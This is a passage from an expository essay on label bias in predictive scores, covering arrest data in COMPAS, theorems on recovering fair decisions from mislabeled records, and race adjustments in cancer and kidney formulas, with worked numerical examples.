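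Fogliato and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the low arrest rates in such places. Police may put less effort into crimes against black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate. The researchers cannot distinguish between the two with their data, and differences in how departments record crimes may also contribute. When they adjusted for the details of each incident, the link between race and arrest was mostly weak and changed direction depending on which crimes they examined, so they warn against drawing any conclusion about the effect of race itself.

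Other evidence is also mixed. People who defend arrests as a fair measure of violent offending point out that the racial mix of violent offenders in victim surveys roughly matches the mix among people arrested. But a match on average could hide errors that cancel out across places and types of crime. A study of crimes that black and white offenders committed together found that the black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. The study is informative because it compares people involved in the same incident, although it covers only an unusual kind of crime. For drug and traffic offences, where police go looking for offenders, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest.

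These differences can distort a score even when it predicts arrests perfectly. Suppose that 1,000 people are on release in Memphis and another 1,000 in Nashville, and that 300 in each city commit one simple assault that police learn about. At the arrest rates above, police would arrest 78 people in Memphis and 162 in Nashville. Scores of 0.08 and 0.16 would then be calibrated for arrest, and a judge would wrongly conclude that people in Nashville were twice as likely to commit an assault. Because more of the Memphis offenders are black, this error would make black people look less dangerous than they are, relative to white people. With drug offences the error probably runs the other way. A label like the one COMPAS uses, which counts any new misdemeanor or felony arrest, includes both kinds of offence, so knowing that arrests are a biased measure does not tell us which way a particular score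 is wrong.

Models also use past arrests as features, and this extra information can be harmful. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that adding a feature can improve predictions of the label while making predictions of the target worse. This can happen when, among people who are alike on the other features, the new feature is correlated with the label and the target in opposite directions.

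Suppose a model predicts rearrest for people with two past arrests, half from a heavily policed neighbourhood and half from a lightly policed one. Two arrests suggest more offending by someone from the lightly policed neighbourhood, because police there miss more crime. If 30 percent of the people from the heavily policed neighbourhood reoffend and police catch 80 percent of those, while 50 percent from the other neighbourhood reoffend and police catch 40 percent of those, the rearrest rates are 24 and 20 percent. Without the neighbourhood as an input, the model gives everyone a score of 0.22. Adding it changes the scores to 0.24 and 0.20, which predict rearrest better but rank the group that reoffends less as the more dangerous one.

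### What tests on the labels miss

An evaluator who has only scores, features and arrests cannot detect any of this. Let r be the share of people with a certain record who reoffend, c the share of reoffenders whom police arrest, and w the share of everyone else whom police arrest by mistake. The share with a new arrest is then

rc + (1 − r)w

Suppose this share is 30 percent. That could mean that 30 percent reoffend and police catch them all, that 60 percent reoffend and police catch half, or that 25 percent reoffend and police catch nine in ten of them but also arrest a tenth of the innocent. The data would look the same in all three cases, so any test that uses only those data must give the same result. This applies to checks of calibration and error rates, and to the multicalibration and reconciliation methods described earlier, which would bring every model closer to the same biased label.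 *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) makes the general point that one data set usually fits many accounts of how it came about.

The problem is common in fairness research. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, found a stand-in label of this kind in 69 percent of the realistic benchmark data sets they examined. They propose assuming some amount of bias and calculating how far a result could move. For example, if 40 percent of a group have a new arrest, and police may have missed up to a fifth of reoffenders but arrested nobody by mistake, the reoffending rate lies between 40 and 50 percent. Of the fairness measures they tested, those based on predictive value were the most sensitive to such biases, and demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of each group, was the least. Demographic parity does not use outcomes,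 so errors in recording them have little effect on it, but it also cannot be used to check whether a score is true.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data in seven data sets, in some runs removing members of a disadvantaged group and in others changing some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. When they tested the models on unaltered data, changing labels had done more harm than removing people, especially when other features revealed who belonged to the group. One of the data sets was on COMPAS defendants, and its unaltered labels came from arrest records, so the experiment measured the damage from added errors and not from errors already in the data.

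Ceccon and colleagues also offer measures for detecting biases in data without outside information. These may be useful as warnings, but the three cases above show that they cannot establish label bias without an added assumption, such as that two groups with similar records should have similar outcomes. If that assumption is wrong, a real difference between the groups would look like bias.

Outside evidence can separate the cases. Clinical measurements worked well for Obermeyer and colleagues because they could link blood tests to the patients who had been scored. Victim surveys are less precise. They can show that police miss many assaults but not which defendants committed them, and they help little with drug offences, which often have no victim to interview. Researchers have also asked offenders about their own crimes, mostly in studies of young people in a few places. Zilka, Fogliato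 and colleagues (2023) estimated the number of unobserved offences to measure how far the gap between crime and arrest distorts risk tools. Their results depend heavily on how closely they assume arrests track crime.

Audits test the process that produces the labels. Kusner and Loftus describe sending health professionals two patient profiles that differ only in the ethnic group associated with the patient's name. An employer could similarly ask supervisors to rate identical work under different names. Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

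### Targets with no agreed fact behind them

So far the target has been something that either happened or did not, or an illness that a doctor could in principle examine. Fawkes and colleagues describe a company that trains a model on performance reviews to predict which applicants will be good employees. Reviews are often discriminatory, so the label may be biased. Fawkes and colleagues also think nobody can measure "employee quality" directly and objectively, because it covers many things. Even unlimited outside evidence might not settle whether someone is a good employee.

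Jacobs and Wallach call such constructs "essentially contested", meaning that people understand them in different and sometimes conflicting ways. They criticise research that assumes each applicant has a true quality that a developer could measure without error. The problem also arises when developers use language models to grade text. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies the concept of construct validity to this practice. A grade can be wrong because the model judges badly, but people may also disagree about what makes a text good.

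A prediction can be true or false even when people created the thing it predicts. Marriage is a social institution, but "they will be married by June" is still plainly true or false. It is harder to judge a prediction that someone will be a good employee when competent people who know everything about that person would still disagree. One manager may value sales most, while another cares more about helping colleagues.

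Thomason's treatment of the open future, described earlier, suggests a way to handle these cases. We can call "she will be a good employee" true if she will be one on every reasonable understanding of the phrase, false if she will not be one on any, and otherwise neither. The prediction is false if she steals from the company and never comes to work, and neither true nor false if she is a brilliant salesperson whose colleagues cannot stand her.

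This indeterminacy also affects scores. Suppose 100 applicants each receive a score of 0.75 for being a good employee. After a year, 60 of them are good on every reasonable understanding of the term, 25 only on some, and 15 on none. The share who are good is then between 60 and 85 percent, depending on the understanding. On the frequency view, a score of 0.9 would be false for this group on every reasonable understanding, but 0.75 might be true on one and false on another.

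What counts as needing care is partly contested too, since Obermeyer and colleagues note that there is no single, precise way to measure health. Their conclusion does not depend on choosing one measure, because black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, both by the number of chronic conditions and by every clinical marker they examined. If black patients had instead had worse diabetes but healthier kidneys, there might have been no definite answer to whether the scores understated their needs.

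An employer can avoid the indeterminacy by predicting something definite, for example that an applicant's supervisor will rate her at least four out of five within a year. That prediction will be true or false. A rejected applicant could accept that the prediction was accurate and still ask why the supervisor's rating should decide who is good at the job.

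## When correcting for bias makes scores more accurate and when it distorts them

Suppose a bank's records show that 450 of 1,000 past borrowers from one group repaid their loans, and its model gives members of that group an average repayment score of 0.45. An auditor suspects that staff recorded a quarter of the group's repayers as defaulters, perhaps by posting cash payments late. If she is right, 600 borrowers repaid, and dividing every score by 0.75 corrects the average to 0.60. If the records are accurate, the average of 0.45 was already correct, and the same division makes it too high.

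The bank's data would be identical in both situations, so no calculation on them can show whether to divide, as with crimes that lead to no arrest. Dividing by 0.75 is also correct only if staff never recorded a defaulter as a repayer. If they did so for 5 percent of defaulters, the true rate would be (0.45 − 0.05)/(0.75 − 0.05), or about 0.57. Anyone who corrects the scores is therefore making a claim about how staff kept the records.

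### What the records measure

The computer scientists Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian described two assumptions people make about such records, which they called worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the records reflect the relevant qualities closely enough that a difference between groups in the records is a real difference between the groups. Under "we are all equal", the groups do not differ in those qualities, so any difference in the records must come from errors in measurement.

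Someone who holds the second worldview can calculate what share of the group's repayers staff misrecorded. If the bank's other borrowers repaid at a rate of 0.60, then on this view the group with the recorded rate of 0.45 did too, so staff must have misrecorded 0.15/0.60, or a quarter, of its repayers. Someone who holds the first worldview leaves the scores alone.

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a third position, held by Corinna Hertweck and colleagues. They allow that two groups may have the same potential but end up with different abilities or incomes because society treated one of them unfairly. For example, women might repay loans less often because employers pay them less. The gap in repayment would then be unjust, but the records of it would be accurate. A score of 0.60 would still be false for a group that repays 45 percent of the time, though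 the injustice might be a good reason to lend to its members on easier terms.

Baumann models biased data with separate parameters for a real gap with unjust causes and a gap that comes from bad measurement. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) points out that the two parameters are mathematically equivalent for labels, and replaces them with one. That is reasonable for generating artificial data, but whether a correction makes the scores more accurate depends on which kind of gap it corrects, and a single parameter doesn't distinguish them.

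Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that fairness constraints on COMPAS can correct distortions in rearrest data, so predicting rearrest less accurately need not mean predicting crime less accurately. They add that they know of no evidence that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. They are right about accuracy in general, but a lack of evidence for a difference does not establish that the rates are equal. The bias in arrest data may also run in opposite directions for violent and drug offences, so lowering black defendants' scores could make them more accurate for one kind of crime and less accurate for the other.

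### A theorem about equal true positive rates

Correcting the scores directly requires an estimate of how many repayers staff misrecorded. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a developer can sometimes reach the right decisions without that estimate by requiring the model to flag the same share of people with the outcome in each group. This share is the true positive rate, and researchers call the requirement equal opportunity. For a lender, it means approving the same share of recorded repayers in each group.

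The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- There are two groups, A and B. The records of group A are accurate, and the model can use group membership.
- For each group there is a best rule, meaning the approve-or-reject rule that makes the fewest errors given the features. The two best rules approve the same share of their groups.
- Each best rule is wrong about the same share η of people, where η is below one half, and its errors fall at random, whatever the person's features. Together with the previous assumption, this implies that the two groups have equal base rates.
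- The records of group B can go wrong in three ways. Some repayers may be missing, some defaulters may be missing, and some repayers may appear as defaulters. Each error strikes at random, whatever the person's features, and no defaulter appears as a repayer.
- The developer has unlimited data and can find the most accurate rule that satisfies the requirement, within a family of rules that includes the best ones and has a finite VC dimension.
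- Group A is large enough and η small enough to satisfy two inequalities.

Let r be group B's share of the population, b₁ and b₀ the shares of its repayers and defaulters who remain in the data, and ν the share of the remaining repayers who appear as defaulters. The inequalities are

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)b₁(1 − 2ν) − ηb₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)b₀ − ηb₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0

Under these conditions, the pair of best rules makes the fewest errors on the biased records among all rules with equal true positive rates on those records. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population, the inequalities hold for any η below one third, however severe the bias, as long as some of B's repayers and defaulters remain in the records and some of those repayers are labeled correctly.

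In an invented example of how the requirement works, group A has 3,000 borrowers and group B has 1,000. The best rule for each group is wrong about 20 percent of that group's members, and staff recorded half of the group B borrowers who repaid as having defaulted.

| Borrowers | Number | Really repaid | Recorded as repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, best rule approves | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| A, best rule rejects | 1,500 | 300 | 300 |
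| B, best rule approves | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| B, best rule rejects | 500 | 100 | 50 |

Without the requirement, a developer would see records in which only 200 of the 500 most promising borrowers in group B had repaid. The most accurate model on these records would reject everyone in the group. It would be wrong about 500 people in group B, compared with 200 for the best rule.

Under the requirement, a model that rejects everyone in group B must also reject everyone in group A. This would remove 100 apparent errors in group B but add 900 real ones in group A, so the model would look much worse than the best rules. The best rules also meet the requirement, because they approve 80 percent of the recorded repayers in each group (1,200 of 1,500 in group A and 200 of 250 in group B). Staff misrecorded group B's repayers at random, so those recorded correctly are a representative sample of all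 of them.

Equalised odds, a closely related requirement, would rule out the best rules here. It also demands equal false positive rates, which for a lender means approving the same share of recorded defaulters in each group. The best rules approve 20 percent of recorded defaulters in group A and 40 percent in group B, because many of B's recorded defaulters actually repaid. A developer could also reweight the data, counting each recorded repayer in group B more than once until the recorded repayment rates match.

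| Method | Repayers missing | Repayers recorded as defaulters | Both, with defaulters missing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true positive rates | Works | Works | Works |
| Equalised odds | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Works | Works | Fails |

Each "works" entry in this table depends on the theorem's assumptions or similar ones. Blum and Stangl show that reweighting can fail when two errors cancel out in the recorded repayment rate. Suppose 300 of 1,200 people in group B would repay. Staff record half of the 300 as defaulters, and two thirds of the 900 real defaulters are missing from the data. The records then contain 150 repayers among 600 people, or 25 percent, which is the true rate, so a developer who compared the groups' repayment rates would find nothing to correct.

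The theorem shows how to recover the right decisions, but not the true scores. In the example, the most promising borrowers in group B have a true repayment rate of 0.80, but the records show 0.40. A model that meets the requirement still approves them, but a developer who wanted to tell them their chances of repaying would also need to know that staff had misrecorded half of the repayers.

### How far the theorem extends

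The theorem's most demanding assumption is that groups have equal base rates, a version of "we are all equal". Blum and Stangl acknowledge that this may not be realistic everywhere, but they defend it for some alleged crimes, for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups that seem to offend at similar rates.

In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) let the best rule's error rate vary from person to person, up to a limit δ, and show that the same two inequalities, with δ in place of η, are still enough for the method to work. For the original set-up, they prove that the inequalities are also necessary, so the method fails if either one does not hold. They also drop the assumption about random errors by letting a model abstain on uncertain cases. If δ is 0.2, for example, the best such model makes no prediction for anyone whose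 probability of repaying is between 0.2 and 0.8. The requirement then recovers the right decisions for everyone else, provided the best abstaining model already has equal true positive rates in accurate data.

That proviso plays the same role that equal base rates did. In each of these results, the right answer for the true population already satisfies the fairness requirement, and the requirement helps by ruling out wrong answers that look better on the biased records. If the right answer does not satisfy the requirement, enforcing it rules that answer out.

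### Simulations in which the requirement fails

*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes software that adds a chosen bias to artificial data and compares a model's predictions with the original data. The first simulation removed positive cases from a minority that made up 20 percent of the population, then corrected for this with equalised odds, which the theory allows for this kind of bias. On average, the corrected model agreed with the best rule on 84 percent of new cases after training on 300 cases, 94 percent after 3,000 and 98 percent after 30,000, although it had only seven adjustable weights. With 3,000 training cases, an uncorrected model did better when a fifth or fewer of the minority's positive cases were missing.

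They then changed the majority's base rate and left the minority's at 0.5. The further apart the two rates were, the more the corrected model departed from the best rule, even with 30,000 cases. More data could not have helped, because the best rule no longer had equal error rates for the two groups.

Baumann simulated a lender whose records show men repaying more often than women. In one version the gap was real, and requiring equal true positive rates worked as intended with little loss of accuracy. In the other, women were as creditworthy as men but the records were skewed, as they might be if bank clerks gave men more leeway with deadlines. The stronger the skew, the less accurately the model predicted women's true creditworthiness, and requiring equal true positive rates did not fix this.

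This seems to contradict Blum and Stangl, whose theorem covers repayers recorded as defaulters. The results differ because they make different assumptions about which repayers staff misrecord. Baumann's model lowers every woman's recorded creditworthiness by the same amount, so only women just above the cut-off have their labels changed. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women would repay, but the records list the 20 least creditworthy of those 50 women as defaulters. A lender that approves 40 of the 50 male repayers meets the requirement by approving 24 of the 30 women recorded as repayers. It then approves 80 percent of recorded repayers in both groups, but only 48 percent of the women who would actually repay.

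Approving the same share of men and women did work in this simulation, and so did leaving gender out of the model. Both methods ignore at least the part of the label skew that depends on gender. Baumann cautions that equal approval rates did well partly because the simulated skew was simple. When the gap was real, equal approval rates reduced accuracy.

Fawkes and colleagues calculated how far a fairness measure could be from the truth, rather than testing whether a correction recovers the right model. They trained a model on census data about income to satisfy equalised odds, then allowed for up to 5 percent of the labels to be wrong and up to 5 percent of the population to be missing. In the worst case, the true gap in error rates between groups could be as large as possible. That case may be unlikely, but because it can't be ruled out, satisfying equalised odds on such data proves little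 without further assumptions.

They add that a lender can create a gap itself if it approves loans with a fair model but sets interest rates with an old one that charges some customers more. Those customers' default records are then accurate, but only for loans at the higher rate.

### Equalising error rates at random

These corrections all try to undo an error in the data, but other methods change predictions that may have been right. In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed a way to give any existing classifier equal error rates across groups without retraining it. If adjusting thresholds is not enough to equalize the rates, the method makes some decisions at random.

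Suppose a lender's model approves 80 percent of repayers and 20 percent of defaulters in group X, and 90 percent of repayers and 10 percent of defaulters in group Y. Group Y has 1,600 applicants, half of whom would repay. The lender cannot easily improve its predictions for X, but it can make its predictions for Y worse by reversing one in eight of that group's decisions, chosen at random.

| Group Y | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Wrong decisions |
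|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 720 of 800 | 80 of 800 | 160 |
| After | 640 of 800 | 160 of 800 | 320 |

The error rates of the two groups are now equal. On the outcome view, the lender has made 180 true predictions false and 20 false ones true, and nothing about those 200 people explains the change. Hardt and colleagues saw an advantage in this loss of accuracy, because a lender that has to accept it in the group it predicts well has a reason to collect better data on the other group.

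If a lender reports scores, calibration also matters, but the impossibility results show that it generally conflicts with equal error rates across groups. In 2017 Geoff Pleiss and colleagues found that calibrated scores can in general equalise only one kind of error, and that no method of doing this is better than withholding information at random. To withhold it, an agency would randomly pick some members of the group with the more accurate scores and give each of them the group's base rate instead.

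Suppose 1,000 people in a group have a score of 0.9, another 1,000 have 0.1, and both scores are calibrated. Those who have the outcome have an average score of 0.82. To lower that to 0.74, the corresponding average in another group, the agency picks a quarter of the 2,000 people at random and gives them the base rate of 0.5. Half of those 500 have the outcome, so the new scores are still calibrated. On the frequency view, 0.5 is true of the 500 as a set. But the average squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.13, because the agency has discarded information that had let it give 250 of these people a score of 0.9 and the other 250 a score of 0.1. Pleiss and colleagues called their findings unsettling. A doctor who did this with scores for a disease would be withholding what she knew from randomly chosen patients.

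### Race in a cancer score

Medical researchers disagree about whether formulas should include a patient's race. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested whether leaving it out removes bias. They predicted which of 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69 percent of whom were black, would develop colorectal cancer within ten years.

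A family history of the disease is a known risk factor, but clinicians record it less reliably for black patients. In the study, 5.9 percent of black and 8.4 percent of white participants reported a known family history, while 7.2 percent of black and 4.4 percent of white participants did not know their family history. Yet cancer was slightly more common among black participants (1.5 percent versus 1.3 percent). A reported family history was associated with 74 percent higher odds of cancer for white participants but made no measurable difference for black participants.

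The model without race had to give family history the same weight for everyone. It raised the predicted odds by 26 percent for people with a family history, which was too little for white participants and too much for black ones. It also underestimated black participants' risk overall. The model with race had a separate starting level and family history weight for each group, and its scores were better calibrated for both. Black participants made up 74.4 percent of the top-scoring half of the sample under this model, compared with 66.1 percent under the model without race. If doctors had used the scores to decide whom to screen, leaving out race would have sent fewer black patients for screening.

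The gain came mostly from the level of the scores, and their order hardly improved. Among black participants, the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people, rose only from 0.608 to 0.611. Missing family histories cannot explain the whole difference between the groups. If one in ten of the black participants with no reported history had one, and a history mattered as much for them as for white participants, the increase in odds would fall only from 74 to about 62 percent. Mistaken reports may explain more of the difference. Zink and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried several other ways of coding family history and counting cancers.

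Unlike in the bank's case, the faulty records here concerned a feature, and the researchers could compare the scores with cancer registries and death records, so they did not have to make an assumption about whether black and white patients were equally at risk. Baumann found the same in a simulation of college admissions in which test scores understated one group's ability. A model that could use group membership corrected for this, and one that could not became less accurate and less fair. Zink and colleagues warn that their result would not carry over to a model trained on a biased label.

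### Race in a kidney formula

Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres, adjusted for body size. A 2009 formula multiplied eGFR by 1.159 for black patients, because black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, more creatinine at the same level of kidney function. American patients can usually start to collect waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR is 20 or less. Under this formula, a white patient with an eGFR of 18 could qualify, while a black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level would have an eGFR of 20.9 and would not.

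In 2021 Lesley Inker and colleagues published a new formula that does not use race, and a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended that laboratories adopt it. Kidney function is a present fact about a patient, which researchers can measure directly by timing how fast the kidneys clear an injected substance. Inker and colleagues compared the formulas' estimates with such measurements in 4,050 people, of whom 14 percent were black. The table gives the median error.

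| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The old formula overstated black patients' kidney function because the multiplier was too large. Deleting the multiplier made the formula understate their kidney function by more than it had overstated it. The 2021 formula splits the error between black patients and everyone else. It is about as far off for black patients as the old formula was and further off for everyone else, and the gap between the groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5. Removing race therefore did not make the scores more accurate on average.

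There were other reasons to remove the race multiplier. Race is a poor stand-in for whatever makes creatinine differ, and a multiplier that fits a group's average will be wrong for many of its members. The direction of an error also matters for treatment, because an estimate that is too high can delay it and one that is too low can bring it forward. Inker and colleagues found that formulas that left out race and added a second blood marker, cystatin C, were more accurate than those based on creatinine alone, with smaller differences between groups.

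### Changing a score and changing a threshold

Doctors who worry about late referrals could also keep the most accurate estimate available and refer patients earlier. Baumann separates the prediction, an estimate of the outcome, from the decision rule that turns it into an action. Changing the rule doesn't change the estimate of anyone's kidney function or chance of repaying, so it cannot make a score false.

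Suppose the lender from an earlier example, which gains 200 euros on a loan that is repaid and loses 250 on a default, lends to a group whose true repayment rate is 0.45. It then loses an average of 47.50 euros on each loan to a typical member. If it wants to serve the group anyway, it can lower its threshold for the group and budget for a loss of 4,750 euros on 100 loans. If it raises the scores to 0.60 instead, it will approve the same people but expect a profit of 2,000 euros, and it won't know why it lost money. The borrowers would also have a false idea of how likely they are to default.

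For several fairness requirements, including equal approval rates and equal true positive rates, the most profitable way to comply is to set a separate threshold for each group and leave the scores unchanged. Baumann reports an exception when approved applicants must repay equally often in each group. In one group, it can then be most profitable to approve the people with the lowest scores and reject those with the highest.

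Thresholds affect whether a prediction is true when an agency reports a category instead of the score. If a court's tool labeled people "high risk" above a score of 0.5 in one group and 0.2 in another, the label would stand for different frequencies of the predicted outcome, and a judge who did not know this would misread it. Reporting the score with the category would avoid the problem.

### Telling the situations apart

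The bank cannot decide whether to raise its scores by checking which version better predicts its own records, because the records may be wrong. If staff did misrecord a quarter of the repayers, the correct score of 0.60 has an average squared error of 0.27 on the records, which is worse than the 0.2475 for a score of 0.45. Compared with what borrowers really did, 0.60 has the lower error, at 0.24 against 0.2625.

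Tracing payments can instead settle whether the auditor or the records are right, without any assumption about whether the groups are equal. If the auditor is right, 150 of the 550 recorded defaulters actually repaid, so about 27 in a random sample of 100 should have receipts or bank statements that prove it. If the records are accurate, none should. Blood tests provided the same kind of check on the health program that predicted costs in place of illness.

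The sample can also show which repayers staff missed. If the errors are equally common among strong and weak applicants, dividing every score by 0.75 is correct, and Blum and Stangl's condition on the errors holds. If the errors cluster near the cut-off, as in Baumann's simulation, dividing every score by 0.75 would raise strong applicants' scores too much and borderline applicants' scores too little. Even before tracing any payments, the bank can check whether any large set of similar borrowers within the group has a recorded repayment rate above 0.75. No such set can exist if staff missed a quarter of every kind of repayer and never recorded a defaulter as having repaid.

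To test a correction for a suspect feature, such as family history, the developer needs reliable outcome data and needs to compare the scores with the outcomes in each group, with and without the correction. Checking calibration alone is not enough, because randomly replaced scores can be calibrated. The correction should also reduce the squared error.

Sometimes nobody can trace the payments, or there is no better record of who committed a crime. In the loan example, the bank could then only state its assumption and give a range. If staff missed at most a quarter of the repayers and never recorded a defaulter as having repaid, the group's repayment rate is between 0.45 and 0.60. The bank breaks even at about 0.56, so it still could not tell whether a typical loan to the group makes money.
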